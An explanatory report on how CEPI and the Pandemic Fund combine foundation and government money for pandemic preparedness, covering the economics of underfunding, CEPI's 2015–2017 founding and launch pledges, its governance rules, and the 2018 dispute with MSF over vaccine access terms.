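# CEPI and the Pandemic Fund: joint foundation and government financing of pandemic preparedness, and its relevance to AI safety

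## Why epidemic preparedness goes unfunded, and what the two funds do

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Pandemic Fund are international funds that pay for defences against epidemics, mostly before an epidemic starts. In each, governments and private charitable foundations, such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, put money into one pool under one board. Foundations supplied over 40% of the money CEPI launched with in 2017, but under 2% of what the Pandemic Fund launched with in 2022. How well each mix has worked is relevant to funding AI safety research, which also benefits people who never paid for it.

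CEPI, an independent organisation based in Oslo, funds companies, universities and laboratories to develop vaccines against diseases that cause outbreaks. In June 2026, for example, it announced more than $60 million for vaccines against Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola. The money covers the starting material for manufacture, preclinical tests, the first human trials and a stock of doses for later trials, according to *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* by Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, which finances vaccines for poorer countries.

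The Pandemic Fund pays for basic public health systems in poorer countries. Its first call for proposals, in March 2023, covered disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Any country that can borrow from the World Bank can apply, and so can some regional bodies. KFF's *The New Pandemic Fund* (2023) explains that the money passes through approved agencies, such as UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the development banks, rather than going directly to applicants. CEPI is also an approved agency. The fund is based at the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee and houses the small staff.

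### The size of the losses

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the expected loss from pandemics at $712 billion a year. A yearly average looks slightly artificial because large pandemics are rare, but a finance ministry needs a yearly figure to set a budget against.

They start from a catalogue of 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 have usable records of deaths and duration. They use the long record to estimate how severity varies, with many small epidemics and very few enormous ones. They estimate frequency from only the latest 20 years of data, because antibiotics and better hospitals have made the older rate a poor guide. Together, these estimates give roughly a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. They then convert the losses at each severity into dollars. They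 value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average for what economists call the value of a statistical life. They estimate lost economic output from five past pandemics, and scale lost schooling to lost output. Deaths make up 73% of the total loss, output 16% and schooling 11%.

Adding up all future losses and discounting them at 4% a year gives $17.8 trillion, and 4% of that is $712 billion. This is a level yearly equivalent of a stream of losses that grows with incomes, at an assumed 1.6% a year. It is higher than the expected loss in the first year, which the paper's formula puts at about $427 billion:

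712 ≈ 427 × 0.04 / (0.04 − 0.016)

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Halving the assumed frequency of pandemics halves the annual loss, to $356 billion. Using a 2% discount rate instead raises the loss to $2.1 trillion. The main estimate also caps severity at the highest credible death toll for the 1918 flu, and removing that cap raises the loss to $1.5 trillion. The output estimate rests on only five data points, but this matters less because deaths account for most of the total. The method supports little more precision than "hundreds of billions of dollars a year."

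Not all of that loss is avoidable. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the benefit of one kind of preparation, building spare vaccine factories in advance. A programme costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards would, by their estimate, leave the world more than $500 billion better off than waiting until the next pandemic to build them.

### Why companies and governments underpay

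Companies mostly cannot collect the returns on epidemic preparedness, however large they are. When the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak became an international emergency, no vaccine against the virus was licensed or in advanced development. Gavi blames the market rather than the science: outbreaks are rare and sporadic, so a manufacturer faces uncertain demand and has no guaranteed buyer. Gavi is promoting its own funding scheme, but economists commonly give the same explanation. About 70% of vaccine programmes have failed in clinical trials over two decades, and a company has to recover the cost of its failures from its successes.

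Even a vaccine that everyone wants earns its maker only a small fraction of its value to society. Covid-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021. These figures measure slightly different things, a price and the value of production capacity, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The economist Michael Kremer describes the problem in *Infectious Disease* (2006), a collection of expert papers from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Once a company has invested in a vaccine, countries have every incentive to push the price down towards the cost of manufacture, and companies can anticipate this before they invest.

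Governments have a different problem. A vaccine for an outbreak disease is at least partly a global public good, meaning it benefits people in all countries, whether or not they paid for it. Suppose ten countries would each gain 30 from a vaccine that costs 100 to develop. A country that pays alone spends 100 to gain 30, so none does. If all ten split the cost, each pays 10 to gain 30.

But any one country would do better still by free riding, which means letting the other nine pay while it keeps its gain of 30 and spends nothing. The nine would still come out ahead, at about 11 each, and so would four payers at 25 each. With only three payers, each would spend about 33, which is more than the 30 it gains. Up to six countries can therefore refuse to pay without losing the vaccine, and each would prefer to be one of them.

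Within a country, the state can settle who pays for a public good by taxing everyone. *Global public goods for health* points out that no world government exists to do the same between countries. It gives the example of Ebola, where earlier investment in vaccines and diagnostics could have given health workers better tools against the West African outbreak.

A foundation that cares about health everywhere counts the whole benefit of 300, so it would gladly pay the cost of 100. If it has only 75 to give, the remaining 25 is less than any single country's gain, and one government might cover it. This is the simplest argument for combining foundation and government money. However, the prospect of foundation money also gives governments a reason to wait until they see how much the foundation will contribute.

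The invented example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real countries differ in size. If one of the ten countries gained 120, it would buy the vaccine by itself. Glennerster and colleagues find a similar result for spare vaccine capacity. By acting alone, the United States would gain $61 billion over the status quo and Brazil would gain $15 billion, so on their numbers it makes no sense for every country to do nothing. This may apply less to research, because a country can reserve factory capacity for its own people first, but it is harder to keep research results at home.

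The record also suggests that governments pass up such bargains. Scott Barrett, another economist writing for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, examined smallpox eradication, on which international donors spent about $98 million in all. The United States alone has saved about $150 million a year since, so it could have paid the entire international bill and recovered the money within a year. Yet the campaign had constant difficulty raising money. Barrett suggests that each country preferred others to pay, and that a benefit spread so thinly over everyone had no strong lobby behind it. The later polio campaign calculated a fair share for each of 22 traditional donor countries. Seven paid at least their share, nine paid less and six paid nothing.

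### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

In the ten-country example, all money is interchangeable, so it only matters whether the total reaches 100. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other ways that efforts can combine. Here, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n countries, and X is the amount of the good that everyone gets.

- Summation, the textbook case: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = the smallest of the xᵢ
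- Best-shot: X = the largest of the xᵢ

A weakest-link good is only as effective as its weakest part. A dyke around an island is an example, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. A best-shot good depends on the single best effort, and once that effort succeeds, the others add nothing.

Hirshleifer showed that free riding does less damage to weakest-link goods than to summation goods, and more damage to best-shot goods. Someone who neglects their stretch of a dyke is flooded along with everyone else, so they gain little by shirking. With a best-shot good, any effort short of the best is wasted, so everyone waits for someone else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which people contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported this ordering.

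Vaccine research is close to a best-shot public good, because one working vaccine is enough for the world and several mediocre ones can't replace it. The fit is imperfect because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will be the best. If three independent candidates each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). This is why CEPI backed three different vaccine technologies against Bundibugyo instead of one. Real candidates against the same virus probably share some ways of failing, so the actual gain from diversifying is smaller.

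Outbreak detection is closer to a weakest-link task, because a new virus that spreads unnoticed in the country with the poorest laboratories becomes a problem for countries with excellent ones. The label fits only loosely here too, since a well-equipped country can still detect imported cases, though later and at greater cost. Barrett reserves the term for eradication, where it applies strictly. In 2003, for example, the Nigerian state of Kano refused to join a national polio vaccination drive, and nine countries that had been free of polio imported the virus from Nigeria that year. Barrett classes the expert investigation of a strange outbreak as best-shot, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention often does it for everyone. Surveillance therefore includes both kinds of task. In *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health*, Sandler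 and Arce (2002) sorted health activities partly by how contributions combine, and concluded that some, but by no means all, need international cooperation.

The distinction affects who should receive the money. Vaccine money should go to the teams most likely to succeed, wherever they work, and splitting it evenly among countries would waste most of it. Detection money should go to the least prepared countries, because another laboratory in a well-prepared country like Switzerland adds very little. On paper, CEPI and the Pandemic Fund follow this division fairly closely.

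Because countries differ in their means and stakes, detection can still need substantial outside help, even though free riding does less damage to weakest-link goods than to goods like vaccines. Barrett argues that the last country to eliminate a disease may be a poor one that receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit, in which case rich countries or foundations have to pay. The same reasoning applies to laboratories, since a finance minister in a country where children are dying of malaria is not free riding by declining to buy equipment for a virus that may never come.

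Money alone is also not enough for surveillance or vaccines. Surveillance helps other countries only if the government reports what it finds, and a government that reports an outbreak risks trade restrictions. Barrett thought the main failure in the 2003 SARS epidemic was in reporting more than in detection. A vaccine is a public good only for those who can get it. Patents, secrecy or a shortage of doses can shut countries out, so a fund that pays for research must still settle who receives the vaccine.

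### How the money moves

Push funding pays for research and development in advance, whether or not it succeeds. CEPI's $60 million for three approaches to Bundibugyo vaccines is push funding. With pull funding, funders promise to buy or reward a product once it exists. Kremer gives the example of donors who guarantee $20 a person for the first 250 million people immunised with a malaria vaccine that meets set standards. The donors would pay up to $5 billion, or nothing if no such vaccine appears.

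With push funding, the funder picks the candidates and bears the losses, whereas pull funding shifts both to companies, provided they believe the funder's promise to pay. Kremer thought donors underused pull funding. Barrett, in the same volume, was more doubtful, because governments find it hard to bind themselves years ahead and the promise is itself a public good on which other countries can free ride. In practice, the two categories overlap. Gavi describes the $40 million it approved in 2026 to accompany CEPI's money as pull funding because it addresses commercial risk, although the money could help manufacturers build capacity before anyone knows whether a vaccine will reach the market.

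Seed money is early money meant to start an institution that others will later pay for, as when a foundation covers a new fund's first projects in the hope that governments will take over. A pledge is a public promise of money. It becomes a contribution when the donor signs an agreement, though the cash may arrive years later. By KFF's count, donors had pledged $1.9 billion to the Pandemic Fund by May 2023 but had paid in only $1.1 billion. The United States accounted for $700 million of the pledges and $450 million of the payments.

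A replenishment is a fundraising round that pays for a fund's next multi-year period. CEPI works in five-year periods: CEPI 1.0 (2017–2021), CEPI 2.0 (2022–2026) and CEPI 3.0 (2027–2031). Its 2026 replenishment raises money for CEPI 3.0.

Additionality is how much of the money or activity would not have existed without the fund. If a government gives 50 to a new fund and cuts 50 from its other health aid, the fund gains 50 but the additionality is zero. Additionality is the hardest of these quantities to measure because nobody can observe what donors would otherwise have done. The Pandemic Fund's founders made it a central aim, but KFF reports that the early American payments came partly from the existing global health budget of USAID, the US aid agency, and that Congress authorized the administration to transfer more global health money to the fund.

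## The founding of CEPI, 2015–2017

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015 killed more than 11,300 people before anyone had an effective vaccine (Lincoln Daily News, *Global coalition aims to outpace epidemics with new vaccines*). By 2009, researchers had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys, with encouraging results (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015, *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund*). Only one of the seven went into healthy human volunteers before the epidemic, and work on it then stopped.

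The US government had paid for most Ebola research, largely because it feared the virus could be used as a bioterrorist weapon. CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016) describes investment from the rest of the world as virtually non-existent. A vaccine that protects monkeys still needs a batch made to the standard required for human use and several rounds of trials, and almost nobody had paid for these steps.

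Once the epidemic was under way, companies, governments, universities and charities took less than a year to plan and run more than a dozen vaccine trials. A vaccine from the Public Health Agency of Canada, acquired and manufactured by Merck, proved highly effective in a trial in Guinea. But by the time anyone in West Africa could get a dose, the epidemic was fading. CEPI's planners thought the trials of effectiveness could have begun six months earlier if researchers had already finished the early human trials. They estimated that declaring an international emergency earlier would also have saved six months, as would agreeing on trial designs and regulatory rules in advance. The stalled candidates were therefore one of several causes of delay, and research funding could fix only some of those causes.

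### The 2015 proposal

Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar published their proposal in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2015. Plotkin had helped develop the rubella vaccine, and Mahmoud had developed vaccines for Merck. Both belonged to the Foundation for Vaccine Research, which CIDRAP News' *Experts propose $2 billion global vaccine fund* describes as privately funded. Farrar was the director of Wellcome, so one of CEPI's later funders was involved from early on.

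They argued that vaccines were getting stuck in a "valley of death" between good results in animals and the first evidence of a protective immune response in people. Human vaccine trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests the immune response in a larger one, and phase 3 tests whether the vaccine prevents disease. University laboratories and small biotechnology companies can usually get a candidate as far as good animal results, but they can't afford to manufacture doses for humans and run the trials.

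Developing a new vaccine required an investment of $500 million to $1 billion or more, including factories, and only about 7% of projects that reached the preclinical stage (laboratory and animal tests) ended in a licensed product. Large companies could afford this, but only four of them still focused on vaccine development: GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. Vaccines for Ebola, MERS or chikungunya were likely to earn too little to justify the investment and the risk of failure.

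Plotkin and colleagues proposed a global fund to pay for the missing stage. Scientists and biotechnology companies would compete for grants, an independent panel would judge the proposals, and the fund would renew a grant only if the project met its milestones. The money would cover large-animal tests, manufacturing, phase 1 and 2 trials, and a small stockpile for emergencies. It would not cover phase 3, the most expensive part. A pharmaceutical company would have to run that, most likely with government help.

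Plotkin and colleagues wanted at least $2 billion to start, and compared this with the $8 billion that the Ebola emergency had cost so far. Governments would supply half, and foundations and industry the other half. This was an unusual mix for global health. Governments supplied 95% of the money at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and 80% at Gavi. Plotkin and colleagues listed governments among the possible sources of "seed money", so they weren't proposing that foundations pay first and governments take over later.

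They wrote that if a fund had got just one Ebola vaccine candidate through safety and immune-response tests in humans before 2014, health workers could have begun vaccinating at the start of the epidemic. By their own account, though, one candidate had already been through a phase 1 trial, and that did not help anyone in 2014. Early trials are useful in an emergency only if someone continues the project afterwards and stores some doses. The proposed fund would have done both, so the case for it still holds, but the promise of vaccination from the first day was optimistic because nobody would yet have known whether the vaccine prevented Ebola.

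The proposal had no funding when it was published. In August 2015, Mahmoud told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs that he and his co-authors still needed to talk to philanthropists and governments about money.

### From proposal to institution

Governments and foundations were already discussing the problem by then. In March 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, who was chairing the G7, had convened an expert meeting in Berlin on epidemic research, chaired by Bill Gates. Four expert reviews of the Ebola response later concluded that the existing system had failed. In October, Norway's public health institute and WHO held a consultation in Oslo on how to pay for epidemic research (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015).

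In January 2016 the World Economic Forum brought the interested parties together at its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, where they agreed to explore a new coalition. Three task teams, with more than 70 members from governments, companies, universities and charities, then worked on the science, the form of partnership and the financing. By the autumn CEPI was a legal entity with an interim board and a preliminary business plan. Its five founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the World Economic Forum.

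Norway did much of the daily work through the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which hosted the interim secretariat. John-Arne Røttingen, who came from the institute, became interim chief executive in June 2016. Keeping CEPI within the institute would have been awkward, because the institute buys all the vaccines for Norway's health system and CEPI would be negotiating with the same manufacturers. The founders therefore set CEPI up as a separate non-profit association under Norwegian law.

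The Norwegian government appears to have paid for most of the preparatory work. CEPI's concept note (2016) described the secretariat as "provided by the Government of Norway", with close support from the other founders. The note gives no sum, but the business plan put the running cost of a small secretariat at $4–5 million a year, so the preparatory work probably cost little by the standards of vaccine research. The two foundations contributed senior people, with Farrar and Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation both sitting on the interim board.

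CEPI's plan was narrower than the 2015 proposal, in which Plotkin and colleagues listed many infections, from Lyme disease to malaria, that needed a vaccine or a better one. With $600 million to $1 billion, CEPI planned to have four to six vaccine candidates, against two or three diseases, ready by 2021 for phase 3 trials that could start as soon as an outbreak occurred. It would also invest in manufacturing methods that developers could adapt quickly to an unknown virus.

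A task team scored 12 diseases to help choose the first targets. Each disease had to be capable of causing epidemics, offer too small a market for companies, and allow measurable progress within one or two years. The team ranked them mainly by feasibility and gave less weight to severity and ability to spread. A disease scored better if a vaccine had protected animals, especially animals closer to humans than mice, if researchers knew which immune response signalled protection, and if there was a workable way to manufacture the vaccine.

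CEPI made a less cautious final choice than that ranking method favoured. It picked MERS, a coronavirus that had killed 586 of 1,626 known patients since 2012, along with Lassa fever and Nipah virus. In mid-2016 neither Lassa nor Nipah had a vaccine candidate beyond the preclinical stage, whereas chikungunya and Rift Valley fever already had candidates in phase 2. By May 2017, slides from CEPI (2017) listed public health impact, outbreak risk and the risk of spread between people as criteria alongside feasibility. Starting with neglected diseases makes sense for a fund meant to pay for work nobody else would do, but it costs more because more candidates fail.

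### The launch money

CEPI launched at Davos on 18 January 2017 with what it called an initial investment of $460 million. In its launch release, CEPI (2017) gave these amounts:

| Funder | Amount | Terms at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $125 million | About $25 million a year for five years |
| Norway | About $120 million | "Preparing" to invest 1 billion kroner over five years |
| Gates Foundation | $100 million | Over five years |
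| Wellcome | $100 million | Over five years |
| Germany | About $10.6 million | For 2017 only, with more planned |

These add up to about $456 million, which CEPI presumably rounded up. The two foundations together promised $200 million, about 43% of the announced total. Fortune (2017) also reported that each had promised $100 million over five years. These were all pledges, and some were less firm than others. Norway was still preparing its pledge, and Germany had named a figure for only one year.

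Later in 2017 GloPID-R, an international network of research funders, reported CEPI's initial investment as $540 million from the same five funders. Germany probably accounts for much of the increase, since it had said at the launch that it planned to add more. If the foundations' pledges stayed at $200 million, their share had fallen from 43% to 37%. The European Commission also planned to spend €250 million on related projects, as co-funding outside CEPI's pool.

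CEPI's founders were those who helped to organise it, and not all of them were initial funders. India was a founder, and the head of its Department of Biotechnology, K. VijayRaghavan, chaired the interim board, but none of the $460 million came from India. CEPI said only that the Indian government was "finalizing the level of a significant funding commitment". The World Economic Forum, another founder, was not an initial funder either. Japan and Germany put in money without being founders.

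### What the money could buy

CEPI had raised less than half of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years, and less than a quarter of what Plotkin and colleagues had proposed. Whether even $1 billion would have been enough depends on how often vaccines fail.

The best early evidence comes from *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (2018), by Gouglas, Thanh Le and colleagues, including Røttingen. Several of them worked at CEPI. The paper estimates the cost of getting at least one vaccine through phase 2a, an early part of phase 2, for each of 11 diseases that WHO considered likely to cause severe outbreaks.

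A literature search and enquiries to 414 organisations, of which 64 replied, produced a list of 224 vaccine candidates, 194 of them still preclinical. Based on 138 cost figures from developers and CEPI's own project budgets, the average cost of taking one candidate from preclinical work through phase 2a was $31–68 million if nothing went wrong.

Things usually do go wrong, and published estimates of how often differ widely. The chance of getting through the preclinical stage ranged from 41% to 57% in the studies they reviewed, through phase 1 from 50% to 90%, and through phase 2 from 22% to 79%. Multiplying the lowest figures together gives a candidate about a 4.5% chance of completing all three, and multiplying the highest gives about 41%. With the lowest rates, 21 preclinical candidates shrink to about nine after the first stage, four after phase 1 and one at the end:

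21 × 0.41 × 0.50 × 0.22 ≈ 1

Gouglas and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations, drawing costs and success rates at random from the ranges they had collected. They then used an optimisation model to find the cheapest set of vaccine candidates for each disease. For a disease with nothing yet in human trials, a funder would need to start with 11 to 21 candidates and spend $319–469 million to get one through phase 2a, with most of that money going to candidates that fail.

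The estimated minimum cost for the whole list was $2.8–3.7 billion, with an uncertainty range of $1.2–8.4 billion. This covers ten diseases, because the model left out Ebola, which already had two candidates with phase 2 results. CEPI's $460 million was 12–16% of the central estimate, and the full $1 billion would have been roughly a third.

That comparison is a little unfair to CEPI, which had never planned to cover the whole list. The study's figures for CEPI's three chosen diseases add up to about $0.9–1.2 billion for one successful candidate per disease, which is close to CEPI's fundraising target and about twice what it had at launch. However, CEPI was aiming for two candidates per disease.

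CEPI's plan looked more affordable partly because it assumed that more vaccines would succeed. It used success rates of 57%, 72% and 79% for the three stages, which give a candidate about a 32% chance of passing all three. The same rates appear in the later study's table of published estimates, credited to a 1996 paper on vaccines developed between 1983 and 1994. The preclinical and phase 2 rates are the highest in the table for those stages.

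The central estimate of $2.8–3.7 billion is also less certain than its narrow range implies. It assumes that companies with a licensed vaccine charge more but fail less often, so the lower figure combines low costs with low success rates and the higher figure combines high costs with high success rates. Gouglas and colleagues concede that they based this assumption on common sense and conversations with developers, and that the literature doesn't clearly support it. When they instead paired low costs with high success rates and high costs with low ones, the total ranged from $1.6 billion to $6.8 billion. A conference version of the study, *Estimating the Cost of Vaccine Development Against Epidemic Infectious Diseases* (2018), had given $4.3–6.7 billion.

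Another problem with the cost data is that developers reported their own costs to a team with close ties to a potential funder, so they had some reason to overstate them. But the estimate leaves out phase 3, stockpiles, regulatory work and delivery. It also assumes that one candidate per disease is enough, although a vaccine that has passed phase 2a can still fail in phase 3. On balance, the study supports the conclusion that the launch money was enough to start work on three diseases but probably not to finish it.

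### Who moved first

CEPI's launch could be read as foundation seed money drawing governments in. The two foundations put up over two fifths of the total, and both committed for five years when Germany had committed for one year and Norway was still preparing its contribution. Gates chaired the Berlin meeting, and Farrar helped write the proposal.

The order of events doesn't support that reading very well. Merkel convened the meeting that Gates chaired. Norway co-hosted the Oslo consultation in 2015 and provided the secretariat in 2016, before any of the five funders had announced money for vaccines. In *Norway to increase support for vaccine development by NOK 2.2 billion* (2020), the Norwegian government credited itself with a key role in establishing CEPI. The documents from 2016 support that claim, though the government has an obvious interest in making it. The five funders, two foundations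 and three governments, later announced their money together.

The launch documents contain no record of a foundation pledge made public before the governments decided, a matching offer under which the foundations would pay only if governments did, or an official saying that foundation money had persuaded them. Any of these would be good evidence that the foundations led. In statements published with Wellcome's version of the release, the German research minister attributed Germany's support to the Ebola crisis, and the Japanese health minister cited Japan's existing interest in pandemic preparedness. These statements are only weak evidence, because ministers would probably say such things in a press release whatever had happened in private.

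The simplest explanation for the joint launch is that Ebola gave all five funders the same reason to act at the same time. The foundations may still have affected the amounts. A finance ministry is more likely to approve $120 million if it knows that others will bring the total to a useful size, and each funder may have made its offer on the understanding that the rest would follow through. The order of the announcements would not show such an arrangement. It would also mean that governments drew in the foundations as much as the reverse.

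Belgium, Australia and Canada joined later, during CEPI's first year, and helped bring the total to $625 million, according to Devex's *CEPI, a year in*. CEPI had hoped to raise the full $1 billion by the end of 2017, so fundraising was slower than its founders wanted. By the time these three countries joined, they were following Norway, Japan and Germany as well as Gates and Wellcome.

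## The dispute over CEPI's vaccine access terms

In December 2018, CEPI's board replaced its detailed policy on who would get the vaccines it funded, and at what price, with a two-page statement of principle. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organisation that had helped draft the detailed policy, accused the board of giving in to vaccine companies. The dispute helps show who makes decisions in a joint fund, because funders, companies, outside experts and CEPI's staff were all involved.

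### Who has a vote

CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025) provide for a board of twelve voting members with one vote each. CEPI's funders, which it calls investors, elect four of the twelve, three to represent governments and international organisations and one to represent foundations. The board elects the other eight, who sit as individuals. A WHO representative, the chief executive and a few others attend without a vote. Most decisions need only a majority of the members attending, and the chair breaks ties.

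Foundations have one of the twelve votes on CEPI's board, although the Gates Foundation and Wellcome promised over 40% of the launch money. The board already had twelve voting seats in 2018, though CEPI has amended its articles since then.

Funders also meet in the Investors Council, which is open to any organisation with a binding agreement to pay into CEPI's common pool. A funder that has pledged money but not yet signed an agreement can observe for up to six months without voting. A member that misses a payment drops to the same status.

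The council must approve any single investment above $100 million before the board makes the final decision. Estimates by Gouglas and colleagues suggest that early vaccine projects rarely cost that much. Under terms CEPI (2026) approved in March, a board committee can approve investments of up to $50 million by itself.

CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) give members equal rights however much they contribute, with two main exceptions. Approving a large investment or electing a board member requires a majority of votes, and the funders in favour must also account for more than half of the money committed. Commitments for the current five-year period count in full, and earlier ones count at half.

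The 2017 launch pledges illustrate the rule, although the council has gained members since. Japan and Norway had pledged about 54% of the money but would have had only two of the five votes, so they could not have approved a large investment by themselves. They could have blocked one, because the other three funders had pledged only 46%. The two foundations could not have blocked anything that all three governments supported.

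Money can count for more in board elections. Governments and foundations vote separately for their own seats. If no candidate wins a majority by both votes and money contributed, a second round elects the candidate with the highest average of the two shares. For example, if two of six governments have given 75% of the money, their candidate would beat one backed by the other four, by 54% to 46%.

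The access policy is outside all of these rules. The board can change it by an ordinary majority, without asking the council.

### The 2017 policy

CEPI's board approved its first access policy on 20 February 2017, a month after CEPI launched. The date comes from a review of CEPI's COVID-19 contracts by the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University. CEPI (2022) commissioned and published the review. Legal experts from WHO, Wellcome and MSF had helped write the policy, and MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, sat on the board.

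The policy told companies and universities what they had to accept in return for CEPI's money. MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019) and Ravelo (2019), in *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, describe its main parts:

- **Prices.** The policy went into detail on how grant recipients should set prices, and MSF regarded these terms as enforceable.
- **Intellectual property.** It also had specific terms on patents and know-how, which determine whether another manufacturer can finish a vaccine if the original company withdraws.
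- **Data.** Developers had to disclose information and knowledge from their projects.
- **Publication of terms.** CEPI would publish a summary of each agreement, covering access obligations, intellectual property and how the two sides shared risks and benefits.

The interim board had asked for a review of the policy after one year. CEPI wrote in *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines* that experience with the policy had shown many more ways of working with developers to achieve the same aim. In March 2019, CEPI more bluntly described the old policy as too prescriptive and a deterrent to partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. MSF gave a similar but less sympathetic explanation, saying that the board gave way because companies were dissatisfied.

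The companies were understandably reluctant. A large manufacturer may use the same technology for an outbreak vaccine and for products that earn billions, and a grant of a few tens of millions is poor compensation for giving someone else rights over it. The few large companies still focused on vaccines could decline such a grant.

It is harder to tell how many partners CEPI lost because of the policy. In the same month, CEPI said it had committed up to $350 million to vaccine development over the past year, according to Health Policy Watch's *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines*. The first policy was in force for most of that year, so many developers signed contracts under it. MSF believes the board never made sure those contracts followed the policy. If so, nobody knows how well the policy would have worked if it had been enforced.

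### The revision and the protest

The wording on publication changed twice. Under the 2017 policy, CEPI could withhold the summary of an agreement only for "an exceptional reason" and with the board's approval. A draft that went to the board in October 2018 removed the need for approval. The version the board adopted in December dropped the promise to publish and instead has staff summarise the agreements "to facilitate the board's oversight".

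The revised policy commits CEPI to working with others so that licensed vaccines are available at a price that the manufacturer can sustain and that "does not limit equitable access". It includes no price formula, price cap or right to audit costs, so two companies could charge very different prices and both plausibly comply. The board kept the central aim that vaccines go first to the people who need them to end an outbreak, "regardless of ability to pay". Under the new text, CEPI also promises open access to data, and free doses in an outbreak from stockpiles of vaccines still in trials.

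Seven voting members attended the December meeting, the minimum for a full board to take a decision under the present articles. Four votes would be enough to pass one. Katy Athersuch of MSF complained to Ravelo that people who might have spoken up for developing countries were absent, including the Indian vaccine researcher Gagandeep Kang. But Kang told Ravelo that the board had discussed the documents extensively, and she defended the short policy as a clear statement of CEPI's commitment. CEPI had also sent the text to every member in November and asked for comments. The low attendance probably didn't change the result, though it looks bad.

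MSF no longer had a vote on CEPI's board by then. Liu's last meeting was in October, and in March 2019 the board still had no member from a civil society organisation. Els Torreele, who ran MSF's campaign for access to medicines, belonged to CEPI's Joint Coordination Group, but that group only gives advice.

In an open letter of 5 March 2019, Liu and Torreele called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak". They objected that it dropped the price commitments and that the board had left the details to CEPI's staff, whose guidance would be secret. MSF had earlier proposed that a committee of experts review each contract independently. Athersuch pointed out that the staff's summaries would reach the board only after CEPI had signed.

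CEPI replied that it could now assure access in all circumstances, whereas the old policy had covered only those it listed. The chair, Jane Halton, said the board had considered MSF's points in "great detail" and would keep its commitment to report regularly on how signed agreements secured access. Later that month, CEPI published a summary of the access terms in its agreements. Its leaders also defended the revision in the journal *Vaccine*, describing it as a search for "equipoise", or balance (Huneycutt et al., 2020).

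A rigid rule can lose the fund a partner that would have accepted different terms that protected patients just as well. But it also strengthens the fund's bargaining position, because a company gains little by pressing a negotiator for a concession that only the board can grant. When terms are flexible, the outcome depends on how much each side needs the deal, and outsiders can judge it only if they can see the contracts.

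### What the contracts secured

CEPI and CureVac's *Framework Partnering Agreement* (2019), signed two months after the revision, is public in redacted form. It has clauses on a "public health license" and the conditions for using it. Such a licence allows CEPI to develop, make and supply the vaccine, or have someone else do so, for people in an area affected by an outbreak. So CEPI was still asking for strong rights that the short policy did not spell out.

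The O'Neill Institute's *Equitable Access Review of CEPI's Chikungunya Partnership Agreements* (2025), which CEPI also commissioned, provides the fullest evidence on later contracts. It covers four agreements with three partners, dating from 2019 to 2024, all under the revised policy.

| Term | What the agreements contain |
|---|---|
| Continuing the project | All four require the developer to propose a substitute that could take over |
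| Public health licence | All four, with different conditions |
| Price | Varies: some tie prices to costs, one sets tiers by market, and others refer generally to affordability |
| Data | All four require publication and sharing with CEPI, but the content and process differ |
| One year's reserve of finished vaccine | Some agreements; in others the parties only have to discuss what to do in good faith |
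| Commercial returns | All four, for example through a share of revenue from rich countries |
| Access for health workers responding to an outbreak | One agreement |

CEPI's rights to continue a project are the most consistent part of its access terms, but one agreement appears to let the developer ask a court to stop CEPI from using the licence. During an outbreak, a court case lasting a few months could make the licence worthless.

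CEPI came close to using its rights to a reserve in early 2023, when chikungunya cases rose sharply in Paraguay. Its partner Valneva had a vaccine that US regulators would license that November. This raised questions the contract had not settled, including whether Paraguay's government wanted the doses and whether using them early would affect the licence application.

COVID-19 was a harder test of CEPI's bargaining position because rich governments were competing for the same vaccines. The O'Neill Institute read 28 agreements with 17 partners and found that CEPI had obtained its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, found that terms varied similarly in the contracts it could read. CEPI appeared to have kept a public health licence with Novavax and a right to step in at the University of Queensland. Moderna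 appeared to be violating CEPI's principle of access by need.

CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, and its director of access, Emma Wheatley, attributed such differences partly to the "relative leverage of the negotiating parties" (*Independent External Review of CEPI's COVID-19 Vaccine Development Agreements Published*). The O'Neill reviewers agreed, adding that CEPI had limited leverage over governments as well as manufacturers (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023, *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access*).

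This evidence fits neither side's account very well. Access terms remained in the contracts after 2018, but they were too uneven to support CEPI's assurance about "all circumstances". A stricter policy might have improved the weaker contracts, or it might have prevented any contract with the strongest companies.

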